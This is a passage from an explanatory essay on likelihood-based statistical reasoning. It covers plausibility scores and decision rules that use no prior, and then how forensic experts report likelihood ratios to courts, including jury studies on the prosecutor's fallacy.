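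Eva and Stern show that giving up probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. They assume only comparative conditionalization, a few basic rules such as transitivity, and the principle that shared parts don't matter, so that if "p without q" is at least as probable as "q without p", then p is at least as probable as q. Suppose you start out equally confident in heads and tails, with no view on black and grey. If you could remain equally confident in heads and tails after learning that the coins match, then by comparative conditionalization you must already have been equally confident in "heads and black" and "tails and grey".

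"Heads and black" is the same as "heads without grey", and "tails and grey" is the same as "grey without heads". If you were equally confident in these two combinations, you must have been equally confident in heads and grey. By the same reasoning, you must have been equally confident in tails and black. Since you were equally confident in heads and tails, you must also have been equally confident in black and grey, and you weren't. A similar argument rules out ranking heads above tails or tails above heads. So you have no view about a coin you know to be fair, and the same happens if the coins don't match.

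Eva and Stern find that giving up the principle about shared parts to escape this problem makes things worse. If you remain equally confident in heads and tails when the coins match, you will lose that opinion once you learn only that coin 2 landed grey, which has nothing to do with coin 1.

Three commitments produce the conflict, and each is hard to abandon. You could give up being equally confident in heads and tails before you hear anything, but that ignores your knowledge that the coin is fair. You could be equally confident in black and grey, but a general rule of treating unknown possibilities as equal can make you as confident in one proposition as in that proposition and an unrelated one together. Or you could accept that you will lose the opinion, and deny that you should now adopt whatever attitude you know you will have once you are better informed. Eva and Stern don't think any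 of these options is obviously right.

The problem matters for science because many hypotheses, like heads and tails in this example, have no definite likelihoods. Suppose researchers think the emotion and rule explanations of the trolley dilemmas equally plausible before scanning anyone. The emotion hypothesis gives the expected brain pattern a probability of 0.8. The rule hypothesis might give it anything from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on how upsetting people who follow rules find the footbridge. If the pattern appears, the likelihood ratio of emotion to rule is between 0.89 and 8. If it doesn't, the ratio is between 0.22 and 2. Both ranges include 1, so the researchers know before scanning that, whatever the result, they won't be able to say which explanation is more probable or still call the two equally plausible.

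The researchers could avoid this without an exact figure by establishing that people who follow a rule show the pattern less than 80 per cent of the time. The pattern would then be more likely on the emotion hypothesis, and its absence more likely on the rule hypothesis. Since the researchers initially thought the two hypotheses equally plausible, either result would make one more plausible than the other.

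## Can likelihoods give degrees of belief or decisions with no prior at all?

Methods that rank or bound priors yield no conclusion for someone who can't even put bounds on them. Some statisticians and computer scientists have therefore tried to do without priors. They treat the likelihoods as a scale of plausibility and derive degrees of belief and decision rules from it.

### Scoring each hypothesis against the best one

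The relative likelihood of a hypothesis is its likelihood divided by the largest likelihood of any hypothesis under consideration. After seven heads in ten tosses, a 0.7 chance of heads has the largest likelihood, 0.267. The fair coin's likelihood is 0.117, so its relative likelihood is about 0.44. Chances of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 have relative likelihoods of 0.81, 0.75 and 0.22. The ratio of two hypotheses' relative likelihoods is their likelihood ratio.

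The new step is to read these scores as degrees of plausibility and to give a composite hypothesis the score of its highest-scoring member. "The coin does not favour heads" covers every chance up to 0.5 and scores 0.44. "The coin favours heads" includes 0.7 and scores 1. The two scores add up to 1.44, so they aren't probabilities. Giang and Shenoy (2013) show in *Statistical Decisions Using Likelihood Information Without Prior Probabilities* that such scores obey the rules of possibility theory, in which the possibility of a set is the highest possibility of any of its members.

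A plausibility of 1 means only that nothing counts against a hypothesis. The degree of belief in a hypothesis is 1 minus the plausibility of its negation. After the ten tosses, the belief that the coin favours heads is 0.56, the belief that it doesn't is 0, and the remaining 0.44 is uncommitted. Before any tosses, every hypothesis has a plausibility of 1, so both beliefs are 0. Cattaneo (2013), in *Likelihood decision functions*, considers this representation of complete ignorance a fundamental advantage over Bayesian methods.

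It does avoid the problems with the principle of indifference. If physicists split one theory of quantum gravity into two versions, the other theories keep their scores. If we describe a coin by its chance of landing heads twice in a row, "the coin does not favour heads" still scores 0.44, because each hypothesis keeps its likelihood under the new description.

### Belief functions

Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions gives these numbers a deeper basis. A belief function distributes probability weight over sets of hypotheses. Weight on a set supports the claim that the truth is somewhere in it, without favouring any member. The belief in a hypothesis is the total weight on sets wholly inside it, and its plausibility is the total on sets that overlap it.

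Monney (2013), in *From Likelihood to Plausibility*, derives such a function from a model of how chance produces the data. Suppose an urn holds four balls, each black or white, and we draw a white one. Imagine the balls have hidden numbers from 1 to 4, with the white balls numbered lowest. If we drew ball 3, at least three balls are white. We can't see the number, so we put a weight of 1/4 on each of "at least one", "at least two", "at least three" and "four". "Exactly two white balls" is compatible with the first two, so its plausibility is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which is also its likelihood.

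"One or two white balls" overlaps the same two sets, so it also scores 1/2. Scoring a composite hypothesis by its best member is correct here because the sets are nested, each inside the one before. But Monney also describes a second mechanism, in which chance separately determines the colour we would see for each possible number of white balls. Each simple hypothesis has the same likelihood as before, but "one or two" now scores 0.625. The white ball favours "exactly three" over "one or two" by 1.5 to 1 under the first mechanism and by 1.2 to 1 under the second.

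No number of draws could show which mechanism is right, because both give every outcome the same probability under every simple hypothesis. Monney thinks the model should reflect how the data arose, which is reasonable for an urn but hard to do for a theory of gravity. So the likelihoods alone don't determine how to score a composite hypothesis, even within the theory of belief functions.

### A law for composite hypotheses

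Likelihoodists have mostly declined to score composite hypotheses. Chalom and Prado (2015), in *Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm*, report that Edwards dismissed them as "uninteresting to science" and that Royall considered the restriction to simple hypotheses an advantage. Chalom and Prado are ecologists, and their field can't easily accept this restriction because a hypothesis like "the population is growing" is composite. Many combinations of birth and survival rates would make it true.

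In *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, the statistician Zhiwei Zhang derives the best-member rule from two axioms. The first is that evidence supports A over B if every member of A has a higher likelihood than every member of B. The second is that if evidence supports C over B, and C implies A, then it also supports A over B. If A's best member has a higher likelihood than B's best member, the evidence supports A's best member over B by the first axiom. That member implies A, so the evidence supports A over B by the second. Zhang measures the strength of support by the ratio of the two highest likelihoods, though he notes that this doesn't follow from the axioms.

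Scientists can use Zhang's law to answer the questions they ask. In one trial, 9 of 17 patients recovered on a new treatment, and the standard treatment worked about 20 per cent of the time. Royall could compare only selected pairs of success rates. Zhang's law can compare "above 20 per cent" with "at most 20 per cent", and the evidence favours the first by 91 to 1. In a trial with 164 children, the ratio is 138 to 1 for the claim that chemotherapy is at most 10 percentage points worse than radiation, but only 1.4 to 1 for the claim that chemotherapy is better. The law also removes the oddity in Fitelson's spade example, since "ace of spades" and "black card" now tie.

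Zhang also proves that if one hypothesis contains the truth and the other neither contains nor borders on it, the ratio in favour of the first grows without limit as the sample grows. But if the true success rate is exactly 20 per cent, "at most 20 per cent" and "above 20 per cent" do about equally well however large the sample is, although only the first is true.

A Bayesian will object to the second axiom. It is right about belief, since whatever a hypothesis implies is at least as probable as the hypothesis, but it can be wrong about evidence. By the axiom, seven heads in ten tosses favour the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.7 or 0.9 over the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Yet someone who thinks 0.9 far more plausible than 0.7 should move towards the fair coin.

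Scoring by the best member also brings back the paradox of the ticket machine, because it gives "some fixed rule" a degree of belief of 0.999 after any first draw.

### Calibrating the scale

The statistician Ryan Martin starts from relative likelihood but adds a step that avoids this result. *Plausibility functions and exact frequentist inference* (2012) defines the plausibility of a simple hypothesis as the probability, if that hypothesis is true, of getting a relative likelihood no higher than the one observed. A composite hypothesis again gets the plausibility of its most plausible member.

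In ten tosses of a coin, fairness has a relative likelihood of 0.44 or less if there are three or fewer heads, or seven or more. A fair coin gives one of these results with probability 352/1,024, so the plausibility of fairness is 0.34. For a ticket machine, randomness has a relative likelihood of 1/1,024 whichever ticket is picked. A random machine is certain to produce a relative likelihood that low, so the plausibility of randomness stays at 1. If a second draw matches the first, the plausibility of randomness falls to about 0.001.

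The method guarantees that, in the long run, a true hypothesis will get a plausibility of 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time. The paper concedes that the function "acts a lot like a p-value", and like a p-value it depends on the stopping plan. Martin therefore gives up the likelihood principle to get the error guarantee. If the plan had been to toss until the third tail, for example, the fair coin's plausibility would be 0.21.

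### Choosing with losses

A decision also needs a measure of how bad each mistake would be. The rule in Cattaneo (2005), *Likelihood-Based Statistical Decisions*, multiplies an action's loss under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's relative likelihood, then selects the action whose largest product is smallest.

Giang and Shenoy give a good example to test it on. A firm repairs travel clocks under guarantee. Cleaning a clock costs 20 cents and replacing its works costs 50. If the firm cleans a damaged clock, it then has to replace the works as well, for a total of 70 cents. Of the clocks that are merely dirty, 10 per cent stop, 40 per cent keep erratic time and 50 per cent run only for a limited period. For damaged clocks the figures are 70, 20 and 10 per cent.

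| Customer's report | Relative likelihood of dirt | Relative likelihood of damage | Largest weighted loss if cleaned | Largest weighted loss if replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.14 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Erratic | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Runs for a limited period | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The firm should therefore replace the works of stopped clocks and clean the rest. Giang and Shenoy reach the same answer by a different rule, which they derive from five axioms about preferences between gambles. The classical minimax method, which minimizes the worst average cost, would have the firm replace the works of every clock, whatever the customer reported.

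A Bayesian would agree with the likelihood rules if the prior probability of dirt were between 0.25 and about 0.82. Outside that range, following the rules would be a mistake, though sometimes a cheap one. If 95 per cent of returned clocks were only dirty, the best policy would be to clean them all, and the likelihood rules would cost about two cents more per clock.

Cattaneo proves that, under fairly general conditions, the rule's choices approach the best ones for the true hypothesis as data accumulate. The rule can also do better than trusting the best-fitting hypothesis. For example, after a single toss that lands heads, the best-fitting chance of heads is 1, while Cattaneo's rule, with squared error as the loss, estimates 0.75.

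He also warns that any rule that respects the likelihood principle can have arbitrarily bad long-run properties in particular problems, such as the ticket machine. Suppose condemning a random machine is 100 times as bad as passing a rigged one. After one draw, the weighted loss is 100/1,024, about 0.1, for condemning the machine and 1 for passing it, so an inspector who followed the rule would condemn every random machine on its first draw. This doesn't contradict the theorem about accumulating data, because a second draw would almost always clear a random machine.

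When plausibilities don't add, decisions that are optimal separately also needn't be optimal together. Suppose that the data are equally probable on A and B, which are the only possibilities, and that you must accept one of three contracts. The first requires you to pay $3 if A is true, the second $3 if B is true, and the third $2 in either case. The largest weighted losses are 3, 3 and 2, so Cattaneo's rule selects the third contract. If you face the same choice twice, you pay $4, but taking the first contract once and the second once would have cost $3 whichever hypothesis was true. Cattaneo acknowledges this problem. A Bayesian who minimises expected loss avoids it because expected losses add.

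### Eve's test without a prevalence

Eve's positive test gives "healthy" a relative likelihood of 1/19 and "ill" a relative likelihood of 1. By Cattaneo's rule, the doctor should treat her if the harm to a healthy person is less than 19 times the benefit to an ill one. *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models* (2021), also by Martin, recommends the action with the smallest upper expected loss, which is the largest average loss that the plausibilities allow. On his calibrated scale, the doctor should treat Eve if the harm is less than 20 times the benefit. Martin also considers an optimistic version, which amounts to acting as if the best-fitting hypothesis were true, so the doctor would treat Eve however harmful the drug was.

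None of these rules uses the prevalence. Suppose treating a healthy person does 10 times as much harm as treating an ill person does good. Under both Cattaneo's and Martin's rules, the doctor should then treat everyone who tests positive. The table gives the results for a million people, counting the benefit of treating one ill person as 1.

| People who have the disease | Loss from treating everyone who tests positive | Loss from treating none of them |
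|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 499,950 | 95 |
| 1 in 100 | 495,000 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 10 | 450,000 | 95,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 250,000 | 475,000 |

Treating them is the better policy only if more than about 34 per cent of people have the disease. The error guarantee holds in every row, since the doctor treats only 5 per cent of healthy people. But it doesn't limit the proportion of treated people who are healthy.

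### Is having no prior neutral?

A doctor who uses Cattaneo's threshold of 19 enters no prior, but makes the same decision as a Bayesian who gave Eve an even chance of being ill before the test, as if half the island were ill. Cattaneo's rule matches that of a Bayesian with equal priors whenever there are two simple hypotheses and two actions, each of which is a mistake under only one hypothesis.

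Giang (2012), in *A new axiomatization for likelihood gambles*, makes the hidden assumption explicit. Suppose someone will pay x dollars for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing if B is. Their price fits the equation:

x/(1 − x) = likelihood ratio × ρ/(1 − ρ)

This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem with ρ in place of the prior of A. If the evidence favours neither hypothesis, the ratio is 1 and x equals ρ, so we can read ρ from the ticket's price. Giang calls ρ an "implicit prior". In Giang and Shenoy's clock example, the conversions between money and likelihoods all correspond to a ρ of 0.5.

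Giang argues that ρ is a person's attitude to ambiguity, not an opinion about the hypotheses, because the price would be the same for coins, dice or anything else with the same likelihoods. But the price shouldn't depend only on the likelihoods. With a ρ of 0.5, a ticket that pays $1 if Eve is ill is worth 95 cents after her positive test. If one islander in 10,000 has the disease, the ticket's expected payout is a fifth of a cent. A buyer with a ρ of 0.0001 would price Eve's ticket correctly, but Giang assumes that each person's ρ is constant, so the buyer would have to use 0.0001 for coins too.

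A constant ρ can guarantee a loss even where nobody knows any frequencies. Suppose exactly one of three theories is true and the data are equally probable on all of them. Each theory has a plausibility of 1, and so does its negation, so with a ρ of 0.5 a ticket that pays $1 if a given theory is true is worth 50 cents. Tickets on all three would cost $1.50 and pay $1 for certain. A ρ of 1/3 avoids this problem for three theories, but not for two or four.

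Giang's prices are much closer to Bayesian ones when the hypotheses are the possible biases of a single coin. After seven heads in ten tosses, a ticket that pays $1 if the next toss lands heads is worth 65 cents with a ρ of 0.5. Three standard Bayesian priors, all meant to express ignorance, give prices of 67, 68 and 70 cents. Giang hopes such prices can serve as common ground for people with different priors, and they could do so in the coin example.

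### Adding part of a prior

Cattaneo holds that anyone who can define a prior probability, for example from a known prevalence, should use it. His rule then gives the same decisions as minimizing Bayesian expected loss. Someone with less information can start with a prior plausibility ratio and multiply it by the ratio of the hypotheses' highest likelihoods. For Eve, whose two hypotheses are simple, this gives the same answer as the odds form. The method resembles Tokhadze's proposal, except that a composite hypothesis takes the highest likelihood among its members.

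Cattaneo's method also accepts a range of priors. He weights the expected loss on each prior by the probability that prior gives the evidence. For a prevalence of p, the weighted loss from treating Eve is the harm times 0.05(1 − p), which is largest at the lowest p in the range. The weighted loss from not treating her is the benefit times 0.95p, which is largest at the highest p. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the largest weighted losses are 0.05 times the harm and 0.95 times the benefit, which gives the threshold of 19 again.

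Now suppose the health workers are sure that the prevalence is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Under Cattaneo's rule, the doctor should then treat Eve only if the benefit is more than about 53 times the harm. This advice is far more sensible, entirely because of the rough bounds, but it is more definite than they justify. A Bayesian certain of the higher prevalence would also use a threshold of 53, while one certain of the lower would use 526. If the benefit is 100 times the harm, the first Bayesian would treat Eve and the second would not, and a doctor following Cattaneo's rule would treat her.

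## How should a likelihood ratio be reported to someone who must decide?

Decision rules without a prior gave Eve's doctor poor advice when the disease was rare. Forensic scientists also leave out the prior, but they don't try to reach a verdict without it. They report how much more probable their findings are if the prosecution's account is true than if the defence's is, and the court combines this with the rest of the case. The expert answers only one of Royall's three questions, what the evidence shows, while judges and jurors decide what to believe and do.

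### Who supplies what

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2015) published a guideline to spread this way of reporting across many kinds of evidence. The network has more than 60 laboratories, according to ENFSI's *A Primer for Legal Practitioners* (2016). Examiners at one of them had been reporting this way since 2010, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015).

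Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, quote the guideline's conditions for such a report. Someone with authority must have asked the scientist to examine or compare material, typically a trace with a sample from a known source. The scientist must also evaluate the findings in light of particular competing propositions. The scientist then reports a value for the findings, without giving an opinion on which proposition is true.

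The guideline also applies to evidence without good statistics. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, explain that under it a scientist who has no suitable data should judge how probable the findings are on each account, give each probability a number and divide one by the other. Only then should the scientist choose the matching phrase from a scale of words. A newer international standard (ISO, June 2025) covers all forensic disciplines, whether an opinion comes from a statistical model or directly from human judgement.

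Experts leave out the prior because they have no special knowledge of it. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* explains that the prior odds depend on all the information other than the expert's evidence, such as alibis and witnesses, so the prior and posterior odds are both outside the expert's field.

### A ratio of 10,000

Suppose a burglar leaves a partial DNA profile that one person in 10,000 shares, and a suspect has it. If we ignore laboratory errors, the probability of a match is 1 if the suspect left the DNA and 1/10,000 if an unrelated person did, so the likelihood ratio is 10,000.

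If a million other people could have left the DNA and nothing else points to the suspect, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 10,000 gives posterior odds of 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1 per cent. Counting people gives the same answer, since about 100 of the million others would also match. If only 1,000 other people had a key to the building, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and the posterior odds are 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent.

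The expert would write the same report in both cases. Even the 91 per cent is only the probability that the DNA is the suspect's, not the probability of guilt, because someone with a key may have left DNA there on an earlier visit.

### Reading the ratio as the odds

A juror who hears that the match is 10,000 times more probable if the DNA is the suspect's than if it is someone else's may conclude that the DNA is 10,000 times more likely to be the suspect's, which would make the probability 99.99 per cent. If a million other people could equally well have left the DNA, the probability is only about 1 per cent. This mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy, and the doctor would make it by telling Eve that she had a 95 per cent chance of being ill.

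Thompson and Newman's *Lay understanding of forensic statistics* (2015) recruited 541 American adults online to read about a man accused of sexual assault. The victim couldn't identify him, and he had an alibi. When the forensic tests were inconclusive, 3.6 per cent of participants voted to convict. Participants then learned that either DNA or a shoeprint was consistent with him. The expert gave the strength of this evidence as a likelihood ratio, as the chance that a random person or shoe would match, or in words such as "moderate support". The ratio was either 100 or a million, and each participant saw only one version.

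The conviction rate rose to 24.1 per cent with DNA but only to 9.9 per cent with the shoeprint, although the experts used the same numbers for both. Participants also judged whether statements interpreted the testimony correctly, and two of these committed the prosecutor's fallacy. Of those who had seen likelihood ratios, 86 per cent accepted at least one of the two, compared with 78 per cent for match probabilities and 26 per cent for words.

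Morrison and colleagues doubt that so many people reason this way, because the false statements looked much like the testimony and participants may not have noticed the difference. A better test is to ask people for their odds before and after the testimony. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the ratio they actually used, which the review calls their effective likelihood ratio.

Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, did this with videoed testimony about a voice recording. The expert gave a ratio of 30 or 3,000, and some participants also heard an explanation of what it meant. According to Morrison and colleagues, the fallacy fitted the answers of 13 per cent of those who heard the explanation and 17 per cent of those who didn't. These figures exclude people who started at even odds, because the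 fallacy and the correct calculation then give the same answer. With the same exclusion, only 7 of the 232 people who heard the explanation and 2 of the 272 who didn't updated by exactly the stated ratio. The explanation may have been partly responsible, because its first worked example started from even odds.

### Why jurors discount the number

Most people give the ratio too little weight. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that a stated ratio of a million often had the median effect of a ratio below ten. People usually gave more weight to larger ratios, but in comparisons across studies they seemed to respond mainly to whether a ratio was above or below some threshold between 100 and 450.

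Some of this may come from how researchers collected the answers. If participants must give a whole percentage from 1 to 99, they can move at most from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 99 to 1, so their effective ratio can't exceed 9,801.

Some of it may also be reasonable. The expert in Thompson and Newman's experiment conceded that the figure covered only coincidental matches, not laboratory errors or planted evidence. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 comparisons, the probability of a false match is about 1 in 1,000, even if the probability of a coincidental match is one in a million. A juror who knows this should use a ratio of about 1,000, not a million.

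Verbal scales are no easier to use. The review describes an experiment in which people read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution's hypothesis, and 64 per cent treated it as evidence against that hypothesis. The share fell to 32 per cent when people also saw the whole scale of phrases, and was 13 per cent among those given a number.

### Whose likelihoods?

Likelihoodists expect the likelihood ratio to be the part of the calculation that people can agree on. Lund and Iyer (2017), two NIST statisticians, question this for forensic evidence in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. They point out that Bayes' theorem describes how one person's opinions fit together, but doesn't justify jurors in multiplying their own prior odds by the expert's ratio, which depends on choices they might not share.

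One such choice is the alternative hypothesis. "Someone else left the DNA" is composite, so its likelihood depends on how probable each other person is as the source. Suppose the burglary suspect has a brother who would share the partial profile with probability 1/100. A juror who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the DNA is the brother's if it isn't the suspect's would give this hypothesis a likelihood of 0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100, or 0.00109. The likelihood ratio is then about 917 instead of 10,000. If the juror puts the brother's chance at 1 per cent, the ratio is about 5,000.

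Statistical models require choices too. Lund and Iyer took a textbook case in which police find ten glass fragments at a broken window and five on a suspect. The analyst compares the fragments' refractive index, a measure of how much glass bends light. To calculate a likelihood ratio, the analyst must know how much the index varies within one window and between windows. Lund and Iyer had 49 readings from a single window and figures for 2,269 pieces of glass. They tried many models that passed a standard test of fit with these data, and the models gave substantially different ratios.

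They also simulated prints from 10,000 fingers and used software to score how similar pairs of prints were. In 100,000 comparisons of prints from different fingers, no score was above 36. If two prints score 38, they probably come from the same finger, but the data don't determine how strong the evidence is. The chance of a score above 36 from different fingers could be as high as 3 in 100,000 or practically zero. The analyst has to decide how to extrapolate beyond the observed scores, and the ratio depends on that decision. Lund and Iyer therefore want experts to report the range of ratios that reasonable models allow, and to show how it widens as they relax their assumptions.

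### The defenders' reply

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, call this a straw man. They agree that jurors must use their own ratios, and say that nobody suggested otherwise. The expert explains how the ratio was reached, the other side cross-examines, and the jury accepts the ratio, rejects it or adapts it. The expert should also agree with the prosecution and defence on which alternatives to compare, ideally before the trial.

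They also reject the idea that there is a "true value" the expert's ratio may miss. In their view a probability describes a state of knowledge, so the expert and the juror each have their own ratio, and validation studies keep the expert's from being arbitrary. They call sensitivity analysis good practice, but worry that demanding precise data would lead examiners in other fields to go back to simply declaring a match. Lund and Iyer's argument was cited in an Australian case 11 days after it appeared.

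Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, answered the straw-man charge with quotations. One is from 1992, by Bernard Robertson, who later co-signed the 2018 reply, and G. A. Vignaux. They advise experts to tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". A juror who heard that would not realise they were supposed to work out their own ratio.

Lund and Iyer would have the juror treat the expert's statement as new evidence and ask how probable it is that this expert would report such a result if the suspect left the trace, and if someone else did. Experts can help by publishing how they perform on test cases where the researchers know the truth. Suppose an examiner reports "10,000" in 80 per cent of tests where the two samples share a source and in 1 per cent of tests where they don't. For a juror who knows only this, the report has a likelihood ratio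 of 80. Even if the examiner never reported "10,000" in 300 tests with samples from different sources, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, so the tests alone wouldn't justify a ratio of 10,000.

This is a stronger point than the complaint about Bayes' theorem, which both sides now accept in principle, but it affects some kinds of evidence much more than others. Lund and Iyer allow that for good DNA samples from one or a few people, most reasonable models would probably give similar enough ratios. The case for relying on an examiner's personal judgement is weaker. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners' estimates of how common certain features were differed from the measured frequencies by 20 percentage points on average.

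*What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* takes a third position, rejecting personal probabilities and treating the ratio as an estimate, from data, of a true but unknown value. On this view, the ratio should be reported with a statement of its precision, like any other estimate from a sample. This would give likelihoodists the public number they want, but only once the expert has chosen the hypotheses, the relevant population and the type of measurement.

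### What to put in the report

The simplest report is the bare ratio, which measures how strongly the findings favour one account over the other without indicating what to believe. Experts make this measure vague when they replace the number with words. On a scale that Morrison and colleagues base on ENFSI's guideline, "much more probable" means a ratio between 1,000 and 10,000. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports that the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales has used the same phrase for ratios between 100 and 1,000. It also finds that the ratios for facial comparison were lower than the phrases in use suggested.

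Morrison and colleagues recommend that future research concentrate on numbers, with words at most as an addition. But the choice between numbers and words may matter less when people read a whole expert report. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA transfer, describes a study by Bali and Martire that found no significant effect of format on lay people's assessments.

An expert can also add a table of priors and posteriors, so that anyone who can say what they believed before can look up what to believe now. The table below shows the probability that the DNA is the suspect's. It includes likelihood ratios of 1,000 and 100,000 as well as 10,000, in case the expert's model is wrong by a factor of ten.

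| Odds before the DNA evidence | Ratio of 1,000 | Ratio of 10,000 | Ratio of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 to 100,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 to 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The table preserves the division of labour, since the expert doesn't have to choose a row, but the experiments give little reason to think it helps. In a study by Nance and Morris, which Morrison and colleagues describe, the stated ratio was 25. The median effective ratios were between 4.5 and 9 for people who saw only the ratio, and between 4.1 and 5.4 for people who also got a chart of priors and posteriors.

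Nance and Morris's chart used percentages, and Morrison and colleagues think odds would be easier to follow because the reader only has to multiply. But medical research suggests that people may not like odds. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised trial with 329 participants, people found odds and likelihood ratios harder to understand than natural frequencies, which count people. An expert could use natural frequencies by saying that about 100 other people in a city of a million would also match.

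The expert can instead report the prior odds above which the DNA is more likely the suspect's than someone else's. For a likelihood ratio of 10,000, that threshold is 1 to 10,000. As with Eve's test, a rough bound on the prior can be enough to tell which account is now more probable. If the ratio could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000, the threshold is somewhere between 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 100,000, and only a juror whose prior odds fall in that range has to worry about the expert's model.

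A court usually needs a probability higher than just over one half. To reach odds of d to 1, which is a probability of d/(d + 1), the prior odds must be at least d divided by the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 10,000, the prior odds must be at least about 1 to 526 to reach 95 per cent (d = 19) and 1 to 101 to reach 99 per cent (d = 99). The expert shouldn't choose between these figures, since how sure a court must be is a legal question. None of the studies in Morrison and colleagues' review tested whether people understand such a flip point better than a ratio.

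Flip points also help with the problem of the brother. The expert can report a ratio of 10,000 against an unrelated person and a separate ratio of 100 against the brother, without having to weigh the two alternatives together. After the DNA evidence, the suspect is more likely than the brother to be the source unless the juror had previously thought the brother at least 100 times as likely. To get the probability that the DNA is the suspect's, the juror must still combine the two comparisons, using their own prior odds on the brother and on everyone else.
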